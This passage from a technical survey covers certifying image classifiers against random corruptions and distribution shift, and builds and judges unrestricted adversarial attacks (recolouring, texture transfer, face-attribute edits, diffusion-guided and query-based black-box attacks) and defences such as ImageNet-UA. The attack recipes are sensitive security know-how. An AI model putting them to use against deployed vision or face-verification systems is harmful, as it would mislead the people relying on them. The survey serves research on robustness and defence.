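Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives the number of copies:

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, so n = 7.601/0.0002, or 38,005. If f labels 98% of these copies correctly, its probabilistic robustness at x lies between 97% and 99%. The number of copies does not depend on the image size, the network or the type of corruption, so the method works for snow or pixelation if a program can produce random examples. It also applies to an ordinary network, with no noise or voting at prediction time.

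The inequality requires n to be fixed before sampling starts, so the guarantee is lost if someone keeps sampling until the result looks good. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) therefore uses an adaptive version that remains valid whenever sampling stops. *ProTIP* (2024) applies the same idea to image generators. By its formula, 38,005 copies give an error of 1.5 percentage points instead of 1, but easy cases can stop early. For example, about 820 copies are enough to show that PR(x) is above 90% if the classifier gets every copy right.

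The same calculation gives a guarantee about average accuracy if each draw combines a random image with a random corruption. An average of 98% may mean that every image is classified correctly under 98% of corruptions, or that 2% of images are misclassified under all corruptions and the rest under none. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, therefore also reports the share of images whose individual probabilistic robustness exceeds a threshold such as 99%.

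### Very rare failures

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more copies than necessary when failures are rare. Using it to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take an ε of 0.0001 and about 380 million copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound used in randomized smoothing needs only about 69,000 copies if none of them fails, but showing a rate below one in a billion would still take about seven billion.

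Webb and colleagues use *multi-level splitting*, which reaches rare failures in stages:

1. Draw random corruptions and score each by how close it brings the network to a mistake.
2. Keep the most damaging fraction, say a tenth.
3. Duplicate these until the original number is restored, then alter each one at random, rejecting any alteration that makes it less damaging than the cut-off.
4. Repeat until mistakes are common, and multiply the fractions from all the stages.

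Nine stages that each keep a tenth correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The result is an estimate, without the guaranteed margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality provides. If the running estimate falls below a preset threshold before the mistakes become common, the method stops and returns zero.

### CC-Cert

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek et al., 2021) aims to bound small failure probabilities with far fewer samples. It measures how much each corruption changes the network's class probabilities, rather than only counting mistakes.

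Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random corruption. If Z is less than d, the predicted label cannot change, because the top class loses less than half the gap and every other class gains less than half the gap. The probability that the label changes is therefore at most P(Z ≥ d).

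For any positive number t, Z ≥ d exactly when e^(tZ) ≥ e^(td). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level a with probability at most m/a. Together these give the Chernoff–Cramér bound:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

CC-Cert estimates the right-hand side as follows:

1. Apply 200 random corruptions and average e^(tZ) over them, for 500 values of t.
2. Keep the smallest of the 500 bounds.
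3. Repeat this 30 times with new corruptions, take the largest result, and divide it by 0.9 to allow for sampling error.

If d is 0.3 and Z is 0.1 on every draw, t = 100 gives a bound of e^(−20), about two in a billion, from only 6,000 corrupted copies.

Such a small number depends heavily on an assumption. Suppose that Z is 0.1 on almost every draw, but one corruption in 10,000 changes the label and raises Z to 0.5. There is a 55% chance that 6,000 draws miss this corruption, in which case CC-Cert would return two in a billion or less, although the true failure rate is one in 10,000. The theorem behind CC-Cert excludes this case by assuming that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about equal to its mean, whereas here it is about 100 times the mean. If the 6,000 draws miss the rare corruption, they cannot be used to detect that the assumption is false.

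The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained network and for networks trained on transformed images. "Tested" is the share of images that the network labels correctly at every point on a grid of parameter values. "Certified" is the share with a correct label and a bound below one in 10,000.

| Change | Ordinary, tested | Ordinary, certified | Transformed, tested | Transformed, certified |
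|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness within 40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| Contrast within 40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 88.0% | 74.2% |
| Rotation within 10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 67.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 12.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| Rotation and brightness | 22.6% | 21.8% | 30.4% | 27.6% |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Except for contrast, the certified figures are close to the tested ones. For rotation, 71.0% is hardly better than the 70.6% that TSS certified against the worst angle. CC-Cert's practical advantage is that the deployed network is unchanged and runs once per image.

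In two of the 36 comparisons in the paper, certified accuracy is slightly higher than tested accuracy. On handwritten digits with changes in scale and brightness, 13.4% of images had a bound below one in ten billion, but only 13.0% passed the grid test. If both figures come from the same 500 images, at least two images had a bound that low even though the network misclassified them somewhere on the grid. This is a reason to distrust the smallest bounds, though it does not prove them wrong. Researchers still use the method, for instance to certify compressed networks in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026).

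### Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, was 90.7% accurate on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% under defocus blur and 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images and more robust under defocus blur (72.3%), but it scored about the same as ResNet-18 under motion blur (40.7%) and under changes of colour saturation (76.9%, compared with 77.0% for ResNet-18).

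Two networks are too few to establish a general relationship between clean accuracy and probabilistic robustness. For a hospital, the more useful finding is that both networks performed much worse under blur than their clean accuracy would suggest.

*PRBench* gives stronger evidence, though for pixel noise rather than blur. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of training. The noise shifts each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount up to the stated limit. The noise columns cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

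| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Here the network with the lowest clean accuracy is the most robust to noise. *PRBench* suggests that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness, since adversarial training already improves it. That may be true of pixel noise but not of fog, where adversarial training lowered accuracy in tests by Ford and colleagues.

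### Certificates for a shifted distribution

Probabilistic robustness requires a known distribution of corruptions. A distribution-shift certificate instead bounds the average error for every distribution within a stated distance of the original. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how much two distributions overlap. For distributions P and Q over a list of possible cases, its square is

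H² = 1 − Σ√(P(i)·Q(i)).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no case in common. If a classifier has error rate e on the original distribution, its error rate on any distribution within Hellinger distance ρ is at most

e + 2C√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), with C = √(ρ²(1 − ρ²)²(2 − ρ²)),

as long as ρ² is no more than 1 − √e.

Suppose that 10% of a camera's pictures show rain, and the camera moves to a place where 30% do, with the pictures in each kind of weather otherwise alike. Then H² = 1 − √(0.1 × 0.3) − √(0.9 × 0.7), or 0.033, and the distance H is 0.18. A classifier with an error rate of 10% before the move has an error rate of at most 30% after it. The rate would reach 30% if the classifier misclassified every rainy picture and no others, so the bound cannot be lower without further information. If the error rate in rain had been measured at 20%, the predicted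 error rate after the move would be about 12%.

Computing the bound requires the average and variance of the loss on the original distribution. Weber and colleagues estimate both from samples, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence. Their method needs no access to the network's internals, and it gave the first informative certificates of this kind for a full-size ImageNet network. They also tested the bounds on 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and a set of written reviews. The bounds held, but with a clear gap between them and the observed results, partly because random shifts are rarely the worst ones.

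The distance between the original distribution and the one in deployment is much harder to estimate, and Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem. Hellinger distance also works better when familiar conditions become more or less common than when new conditions appear. If none of the original pictures are foggy and 2% of the new ones are, the distance is already 0.1, and the guaranteed limit on the error rate in this example doubles from 10% to 20%. If every new picture is foggy, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee.

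Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which images must move to turn one distribution into the other. They measure how far an image moves by the parameters of a transformation, such as the strength of a colour shift. Their classifier applies one random shift with standard deviation σ to each picture and labels the result, without a vote. If someone has already shifted the picture by s, the chance of a correct label falls by at most

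ψ(s) = 2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1.

This curve flattens as s grows, so the average loss over all pictures is at most ψ of the average shift. With σ = 1 and an average shift of 0.25, equivalent to making one colour channel 19% stronger than the others, accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, roughly the number that ordinary smoothing uses for one image. Using one randomly chosen colour channel at a time gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

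The proof requires additive transformations, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

### Attackers and wrong assumptions

High probabilistic robustness offers little protection against an attacker. In the table from *PRBench*, the standard network withstands 97.6% of small random changes but none of the AutoAttack attacks. Even random guessing can succeed with enough tries. If a classifier withstands 99.9% of random corruptions of a picture, a thousand independent tries have a 63% chance of fooling it at least once.

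The certificates of Kumar and colleagues hold even when an attacker chooses the shift, provided its average size stays within the limit. But the attacker can leave most pictures alone and concentrate all the allowed change on a few, so the certificate guarantees average accuracy but not a correct prediction on any particular picture.

Even without an attacker, the guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value. Of the images it had labelled correctly, the network still labelled 97.2% correctly under uniform random noise, 76.3% under a distribution they optimised to be unfavourable, and none under AutoAttack. All three tests allowed the same changes and differed only in how likely each change was.

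Wang and colleagues intend the middle figure as a cautious estimate for an assessor who does not know the real distribution. Their search may miss worse distributions, so the figure is not a guaranteed minimum. They prove that the worst noise adapted to each picture does at least as much damage as the worst noise that ignores the picture. In their experiments, though, accuracy was 76.3% under noise adapted to both picture and label and 73.3% under noise that ignored both, so the search had not found the worst adapted noise. If the distribution were unrestricted, it could put all its probability on the most damaging change for each picture, and the measure would again be worst-case robustness.

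A mismatch can also leave a guarantee correct but useless. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a statistical certificate with a threshold computed on clean CIFAR-10 images. The certificate covered 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images and 0.02% to 0.8% of corrupted ones, although none of the certified corrupted images changed label.

Real weather also persists, so errors can come in long runs instead of being scattered evenly through the day. If a classifier with a guaranteed average accuracy of 99% over random fog fails only in the densest 1%, a camera may misread every frame for a whole morning of such fog.

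## How unrestricted attacks are built and judged

An attacker has no reason to stay inside a norm ball, a range of angles or the set of images that a generator can produce. An *unrestricted attack* may change a picture in any way, or make a new one, as long as people still see the original class. Every claim about such an attack therefore depends partly on human judgement.

### Two definitions of the threat

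*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into the rules of a contest. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any image, including an ordinary photograph they found by trial and error. An attacker breaks the defence by finding one image that the classifier labels "bicycle" but every member of a panel of human judges agrees is clearly a bird, or the other way round. The paper calls such an error a *confident mistake*.

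A classifier may abstain on every adversarial image, but on a private set of ordinary images it may abstain on at most 20% and must classify the rest correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in almost any image, and they left out photographs their labellers disagreed on.

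The contest was to begin once researchers had clearly beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. In May 2024 the project's code page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still described the warm-up as under way.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition. Let x be a photograph with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. Let x′ be an altered version of x, made by a transformation that no ℓp limit on pixels defines. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

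1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
3. |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks and Δ is a small tolerance.

The contest has no equivalent of the third condition, so a crudely painted bicycle counts if everyone can see it is a bicycle. But the contest is stricter about the class itself. If 40% of people see a dog in an altered picture, 30% a wolf and 30% a fox, the picture meets the first condition because "dog" is still the most common label, yet a classifier that answers "wolf" has not clearly made a mistake. The formal definition also excludes pictures made from scratch, because they have no original to compare with.

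### Recolouring a photograph

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, developed one attack on colour and another on texture. The colour attack uses a colourization network, which adds plausible colours to a black-and-white photograph. A user can guide this network with hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions. The attack works as follows:

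1. Keep the lightness of every pixel and discard the colour.
2. Divide the photograph into eight groups of pixels with similar colours, and measure how sure the network is of the colour of each group. It is sure that a road is grey, but an umbrella could be almost any colour.
3. Take 50 hints from the original colours in the four groups of which the network is surest.
4. Adjust the colours and positions of the hints until the classifier returns a wrong class chosen in advance.

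In symbols, the attack solves

minimise over h and m of L(f(C(x_L, h, m)), t),

where x_L is the lightness of the photograph, h and m are the colours and positions of the hints, C is the colourization network, t is the chosen class and L is the usual classification loss.

The result looks natural mainly because C stays fixed. C has learned to produce smooth colours that stop at the edges of objects, and the hints keep roads and similar surfaces near their true colours. Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing C's weights, which made the optimisation easier but produced strange colours. The altered network painted the grey road blue to make a classifier label a picture of a car as a tench, a kind of fish. It tinted the whole picture green to make the classifier label it as a golf cart. Photographs of these classes often contain water or grass, so the classifier had apparently learned to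 associate the background colours with the class.

### Transferring texture

The texture attack borrows texture from a second picture. It measures texture with a table of numbers called a Gram matrix, whose entries are

G_ij = Σ_p f_i(p)·f_j(p),

where f_i(p) is the strength of feature i of a neural network at position p. An entry is large if features i and j tend to occur in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix keeps the texture of a picture but loses its layout. Bhattad and colleagues pair features from neighbouring layers of the network, which gave more natural results than pairs from the same layer.

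The attack changes the photograph's pixels to minimise

α·(difference between the two pictures' Gram matrices) + β·L(f(x′), t).

With α = 250 and β = 0, borrowed texture alone made the classifier predict the chosen class for 25% of images. Raising β to 0.0001 increased the success rate to 99.9%. To keep the result realistic, the attack takes texture from the picture of the chosen class that most resembles the photograph, and it stops optimising after a few small steps, before the photograph starts to look like a painting.

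### How the two attacks fared

Both attacks made an undefended ResNet-50 return the chosen class for at least 99% of images. Bhattad and colleagues then tested the same images against simple defences and on two larger networks. The defences included JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and feature squeezing, which simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or using fewer colour levels. The table shows how often each attack still worked.

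| Attack | JPEG | 16 colour levels | 3×3 smoothing | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 12.7% | 28.6% | 21.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Colour | 42.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Texture | 32.9% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The colour attack survives JPEG compression best, probably because its changes vary slowly across the picture and compression removes mostly fast variation.

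The images were made to fool ResNet-50, and few of them fool even an ordinary ResNet-152, so the low figures in the last column do not show that adversarial training is a good defence. Comparing the last two columns gives a rough idea of what adversarial training adds. It stopped most of the texture attacks that fooled the ordinary ResNet-152, but hardly any of the colour attacks. An attack aimed directly at the defended network would presumably succeed more often.

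Bhattad and colleagues tested whether the altered pictures looked real by showing 598 crowd workers an altered picture and an unaltered one for three seconds and asking which was realistic. Workers chose the altered picture in 47.3% of trials for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. For ordinary pixel noise, enlarged until its biggest change was about a third of the brightness scale, the figure was only 33.2%.

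These scores probably make the attacks look less noticeable than they are. The study used 600 different pairs per attack but only 200 altered pictures and their 200 originals, so at least two-thirds of the pairs must have shown two different photographs. Workers also chose altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, far more often than altered pictures of photocopiers, even when the changes were tiny. Such preferences for certain subjects are unrelated to the attack and push the scores towards 50%. The workers also didn't have to name the object, so the study tested whether the pictures looked realistic, not whether they still belonged to their original class.

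### Faces, latent codes and colour filters

Later attacks differ mainly in what they search over. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, edit one attribute of a face, such as hair colour or glasses, to make a face-verification system mistake one person for another. An image-editing network encodes the portrait twice, once as it is and once with the attribute changed. The attack blends the two encodings,

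β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c_new),

where E is the encoder, c and c_new are the old and new attributes, and β holds a separate weight for every feature at every position. It searches for weights that fool the system, and a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring weights prevents patchy results.

The attack's success depends more on the many weights than on the attribute. When Qiu and colleagues controlled the strength of the attribute change with a single number, the attack worked on 0.08% of attempts, compared with nearly all attempts when they used separate weights. They also tested the finished portraits on Face++, a commercial face-verification service they had not queried while creating the portraits. At a setting where the service wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in a thousand, 67.7% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 56.1% for the best attack that changed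 pixels directly.

Other attacks search over the latent code of a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. Yang Song and colleagues introduced the term "unrestricted adversarial examples" with an attack of this kind in 2018. They fixed the class of image for the GAN to generate, then searched for a code that produced an image a classifier would mislabel. According to Bhattad and colleagues, these attacks were limited to simple datasets, such as digits and small faces, because GANs were hard to train on datasets like ImageNet.

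Latent-HSJA, a later GAN attack, needs only the classifier's final label. It starts from a picture of another class and moves the code towards the original photograph while keeping the label wrong. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, adapted it to a newer generator and tested it on a ResNet-50. It reduced accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries per image, but only to 45.2% with 7,200. The extra queries had moved the pictures so close to the decision boundary that many regained the right label when saved as 8-bit files.

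Attacks that recolour a picture need no image generator. Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran shift the hue and saturation of the whole picture. Natural Color Fool, by Shengming Yuan and colleagues, recolours each segment with colours that are realistic for that kind of object, taken from labelled scenes. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used Natural Color Fool to make pictures that fool a ResNet-50, then tested them on eight other classifiers, which mislabelled 30% of the recoloured pictures on average, compared with 6% of the unaltered photographs.

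### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent attacks use diffusion models. An attacker can make a small change between denoising steps, and the remaining steps blend it into a natural-looking picture. *ScoreAdv* (2025), for example, follows each denoising step with a small change that raises the classifier's score for a wrong class.

Collins and colleagues argue that such guidance often adds only a faint pattern tuned to one classifier, much like an ordinary pixel attack. Their own method also steers the picture towards a mixture of two classes. To turn a burger into a "banana", for example, it takes part of the guidance from a prompt that names both. It also averages the classifier's response over transformed copies of the picture, such as rotations or crops, which weakens faint patterns and favours visible features. The table shows how well several attacks designed for a ResNet-50 work on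 the eight other classifiers.

| Attack | Starting point | Average error of the other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Photograph | 6% |
| Pixel changes within an ℓp ball | Photograph | 7% |
| Natural Color Fool | Photograph | 30% |
| Classifier guidance alone | Noise | 39% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | Photograph | 42% |
| ACA (diffusion) | Photograph | 50% |
| NatADiff | Noise | 64% |

Part of the success of the two attacks that start from noise may come from the generator. When Collins and colleagues used classifier guidance towards randomly chosen classes, the other classifiers made errors on 26% to 40% of the pictures, regardless of which network had supplied the guidance. The more likely explanation is that classifiers mislabel many of the generator's pictures even without an attack, since a faint pattern tuned to one network should not work so evenly on all the others. If so, 6%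 is the wrong baseline for NatADiff.

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats attack strength and likeness to the original image as conflicting goals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the stronger version of its attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 17.7% without access to the classifier under attack. That version also had the worst image quality of the diffusion attacks compared.

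Chen and colleagues do use the classifier under attack, but only the class probabilities it returns. Their attack works as follows:

1. Run the last 5 of the diffusion model's 20 steps backwards, which turns the photograph into a slightly noisy latent code.
2. Try small random changes to the code, decode the results into pictures and send these to the classifier.
3. Estimate from the returned probabilities which direction favours the strongest wrong class, and move the code a limited distance that way.
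4. Remove some noise and return to the second step, until none is left.

Average accuracy on the same eleven classifiers fell to 21.3% with at most 360 queries per image and to 12.1% with at most 720. On four adversarially trained networks, 720 queries reduced accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%. All four are older networks trained against weak, single-step attacks, so they may be unusually easy targets. In experiments by Fazlija and colleagues, three diffusion attacks against a ResNet-50 with stronger adversarial training succeeded on only 8% to 45% of images.

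A variant of the method also steers the diffusion model towards the strongest wrong class. This reduced average accuracy on the eleven classifiers to 6.1%, but Chen and colleagues warn that strong guidance can add features of that class.

### Automated scores for image quality

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret when the attack adds features of another class. A picture generated from the words "banana and burger" may contain both, so a classifier that answers "banana" is not clearly wrong. Collins and colleagues therefore keep the weight of the mixed prompt low, so that people should still see the true class.

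Like Chen and colleagues, they judge image quality mainly with automated scores, especially the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the overall statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from two collections of images. It cannot show whether each picture has kept its class, because it never compares a picture with its original. If an attack turned every burger into a convincing banana and every banana into a convincing burger, the FID would hardly change.

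Only people can settle this, and some researchers have asked them. Song and colleagues, for example, had crowd workers label their generated pictures. More often, researchers have asked human raters whether a picture looks real. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed these studies and found that none had measured realism reliably, so they designed a larger one.

### What 346 people noticed

Fazlija and colleagues began with 2,966 ImageNet photographs that their adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies correctly. They altered these with six attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion. Of the 599 people they invited, 346 passed tests for colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The pictures appeared one at a time, and participants did not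 necessarily see both versions of the same photograph.

A small study can miss a real difference between two sets of ratings, so failing to find one does not prove that people can't tell the images apart. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data contradict this assumption. They based the 0.2-point tolerance on how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied between their first three experiments.

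All six attacks failed. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the share of ratings that were "probably real" (+1) or "definitely real" (+2). These ratings are at least +1 and all others are at least −2, so their share cannot exceed (average + 2)/3.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | Rated real, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 31% |
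| Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 11% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 10% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 20% |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 49% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 28% |

AdvPP had the smallest difference between the two averages, at 1.1 points, which is still more than five times the tolerance. It combines the classifier's loss with a diffusion model that stays close to the original picture. AdvPP was the hardest attack to notice but rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool nearly always fooled the classifier, but people recognised its pictures as altered or were unsure about them at least 90% of the time. AdvPP and ACA also made people more suspicious of the unaltered photographs, which got lower ratings in those two experiments.

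The colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues did far worse here than in their own study, where workers chose its pictures almost half the time. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attack may need stronger colours to fool an adversarially trained network. Fazlija's participants had also just practised spotting edited pictures and, unlike Bhattad's workers, had no three-second limit.

The sample is limited because the median age was 29, many participants were South African, and all the attacks targeted one network. But the differences are so large that a different sample would be unlikely to reverse the overall result.

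Automated scores did not match people's ratings. A metric closely related to FID ranked Natural Color Fool as the most realistic of the six attacks, while people found it the least realistic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, came closer to people's ratings. It flagged 89% to 95% of pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues consider it a useful first check, at about five dollars compared with £215 for a study with people.

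### Noticing a change and naming the class

The ratings test whether an altered picture looks unaltered, the third condition of the formal definition, but not whether people still see the original class. A purple bicycle looks altered but is still a bicycle, so a classifier that confidently calls it a bird has made a mistake under the contest's rules. Looking unaltered matters if a person will check the picture, but matters little if the picture only has to get past an automatic filter.

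Some attacks are more likely than others to preserve an image's true class. The colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues doesn't change the lightness of any pixel, so an object's outlines and shading remain. ACA redraws the whole scene, and Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. People may therefore also mislabel some of the images counted as ACA's successes. The same may be true of attacks that deliberately mix two classes. Checking this would require asking people to name what they see.

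## Defences against attacks that were not specified in advance

Every proof described so far starts from a set of changes that someone wrote down or learned from examples. A defender facing unrestricted attacks has no such set, but can make a classifier robust to some changes and hope the robustness carries over to others, or clean each picture before classifying it. Either way, a fair test uses only attacks that played no part in building the defence.

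### A benchmark of withheld attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built such a test for ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). A later version, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), has eighteen new attacks and one older one. Defenders may use any training method that does not involve the test attacks. The attacker has full access to the trained network.

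Each attack has the form x′ = A(x, δ), where A is a program that alters the picture x and δ holds its settings. The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the settings that raise the classifier's loss the most while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. PGD takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls δ back whenever it exceeds the limit. As with latent codes, the limit applies to the settings, not the pixels. In the snow attack, for example, the program scatters flakes over the picture and δ sets the intensity of each flake.

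Eight of the attacks form the core of the benchmark. Besides snow, they overlay wood grain, patterned noise or coloured polygons, warp the picture, lower its resolution block by block, alter its JPEG encoding, or imitate a glitching screen. The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight:

UA2 = ⅛ · Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, f),

where Acc is the accuracy of classifier f under attack A with limit ε_A.

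These attacks change pictures visibly, so Kaufmann and colleagues had four raters choose a class for each picture or mark it as too corrupted, and took the majority answer. That answer was correct for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of altered ones. Accuracy was 90.0% for snow and lowest for the glitch attack, at 80.2%. Most of the altered pictures therefore still show their original class.

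### Random snow and optimized snow

Random snow of this kind barely affects an ordinary network. In a test on 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 was 75.2% accurate on unaltered pictures and 74.8% accurate with random flake intensities. When the attack optimized the intensities, accuracy fell to 3.1%. Optimization made less difference for the polygon attack, since random polygons already reduced accuracy to 6.3% and optimized ones reduced it to 4.3%.

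The table compares several ways of training a ResNet-50. The middle column gives the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The last two columns give average accuracy on the eight core attacks with random and with optimized settings.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | Random settings | Optimized settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
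| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 up to 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Defences rank in roughly the same order on random settings as on ImageNet-C, but optimizing the settings nearly reverses that order. AugMix and DeepAugment help with random settings and do almost nothing against optimized ones. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12 to 15 points on random settings but gives the best results when an attacker chooses them.

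Designing an effective attack requires information about the network. In one comparison, trying 1,000 random settings per picture left average accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. An attacker can get some of this information from a different network. For example, snow optimized against a ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 78.5% to 55.5%.

### Which training did best

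Modern networks with large-scale pretraining score well on ImageNet-UA, even some that have no adversarial training.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Snow | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial ℓ2 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, pretrained | 87.3% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
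| ViT-base, adversarial ℓ∞ | 76.8% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, pretrained | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓp robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks, since ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2% accuracy under these attacks, while ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 reduce its accuracy to zero. This conclusion holds for average accuracy, but a real attacker can pick whichever attack works best. The JPEG attack, which also makes small changes, reduces the same network's accuracy to 0.0%. Judged by the most effective attack, only the last two networks in the table have noticeable robustness.

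Even the score of DINOv2, a network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, may be too high. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, PGD left it with 15.3% accuracy, but attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to 0.0%. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The benchmark's own attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might also sharply lower DINOv2's accuracy under the snow or wood-grain attacks.

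On CIFAR-10, several additions to adversarial training improved UA2. PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, increased the UA2 of an ℓ∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4% and also raised its clean accuracy. A method that learns which noise to train on, to withstand several ℓp attacks at once, reached 51.1%. Ordinary ℓ∞ training reached 51.5% with a training set a thousand times larger, made up of images from a diffusion model, so a defender with enough data may not need a special method.

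### Training on a perceptual ball

Another approach is to replace pixel distance with a distance closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this with LPIPS, a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues had developed from the internal features of image classifiers. To compute it, one runs both pictures through a network and records the activations in every layer. At each position, one scales the activations to length one, then divides each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions. All of these numbers together form a long vector φ(x), and the distance between two pictures is

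d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Perceptual adversarial training then solves

minimise over f the average over (x, y) of [max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y)].

This is ordinary adversarial training with a different ball. Finding the worst picture in the ball is harder, because a neural network now defines the ball's boundary. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore search for the x′ that maximises

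L(f(x′), y) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where λ sets the penalty for leaving the ball. The features can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier itself as it learns.

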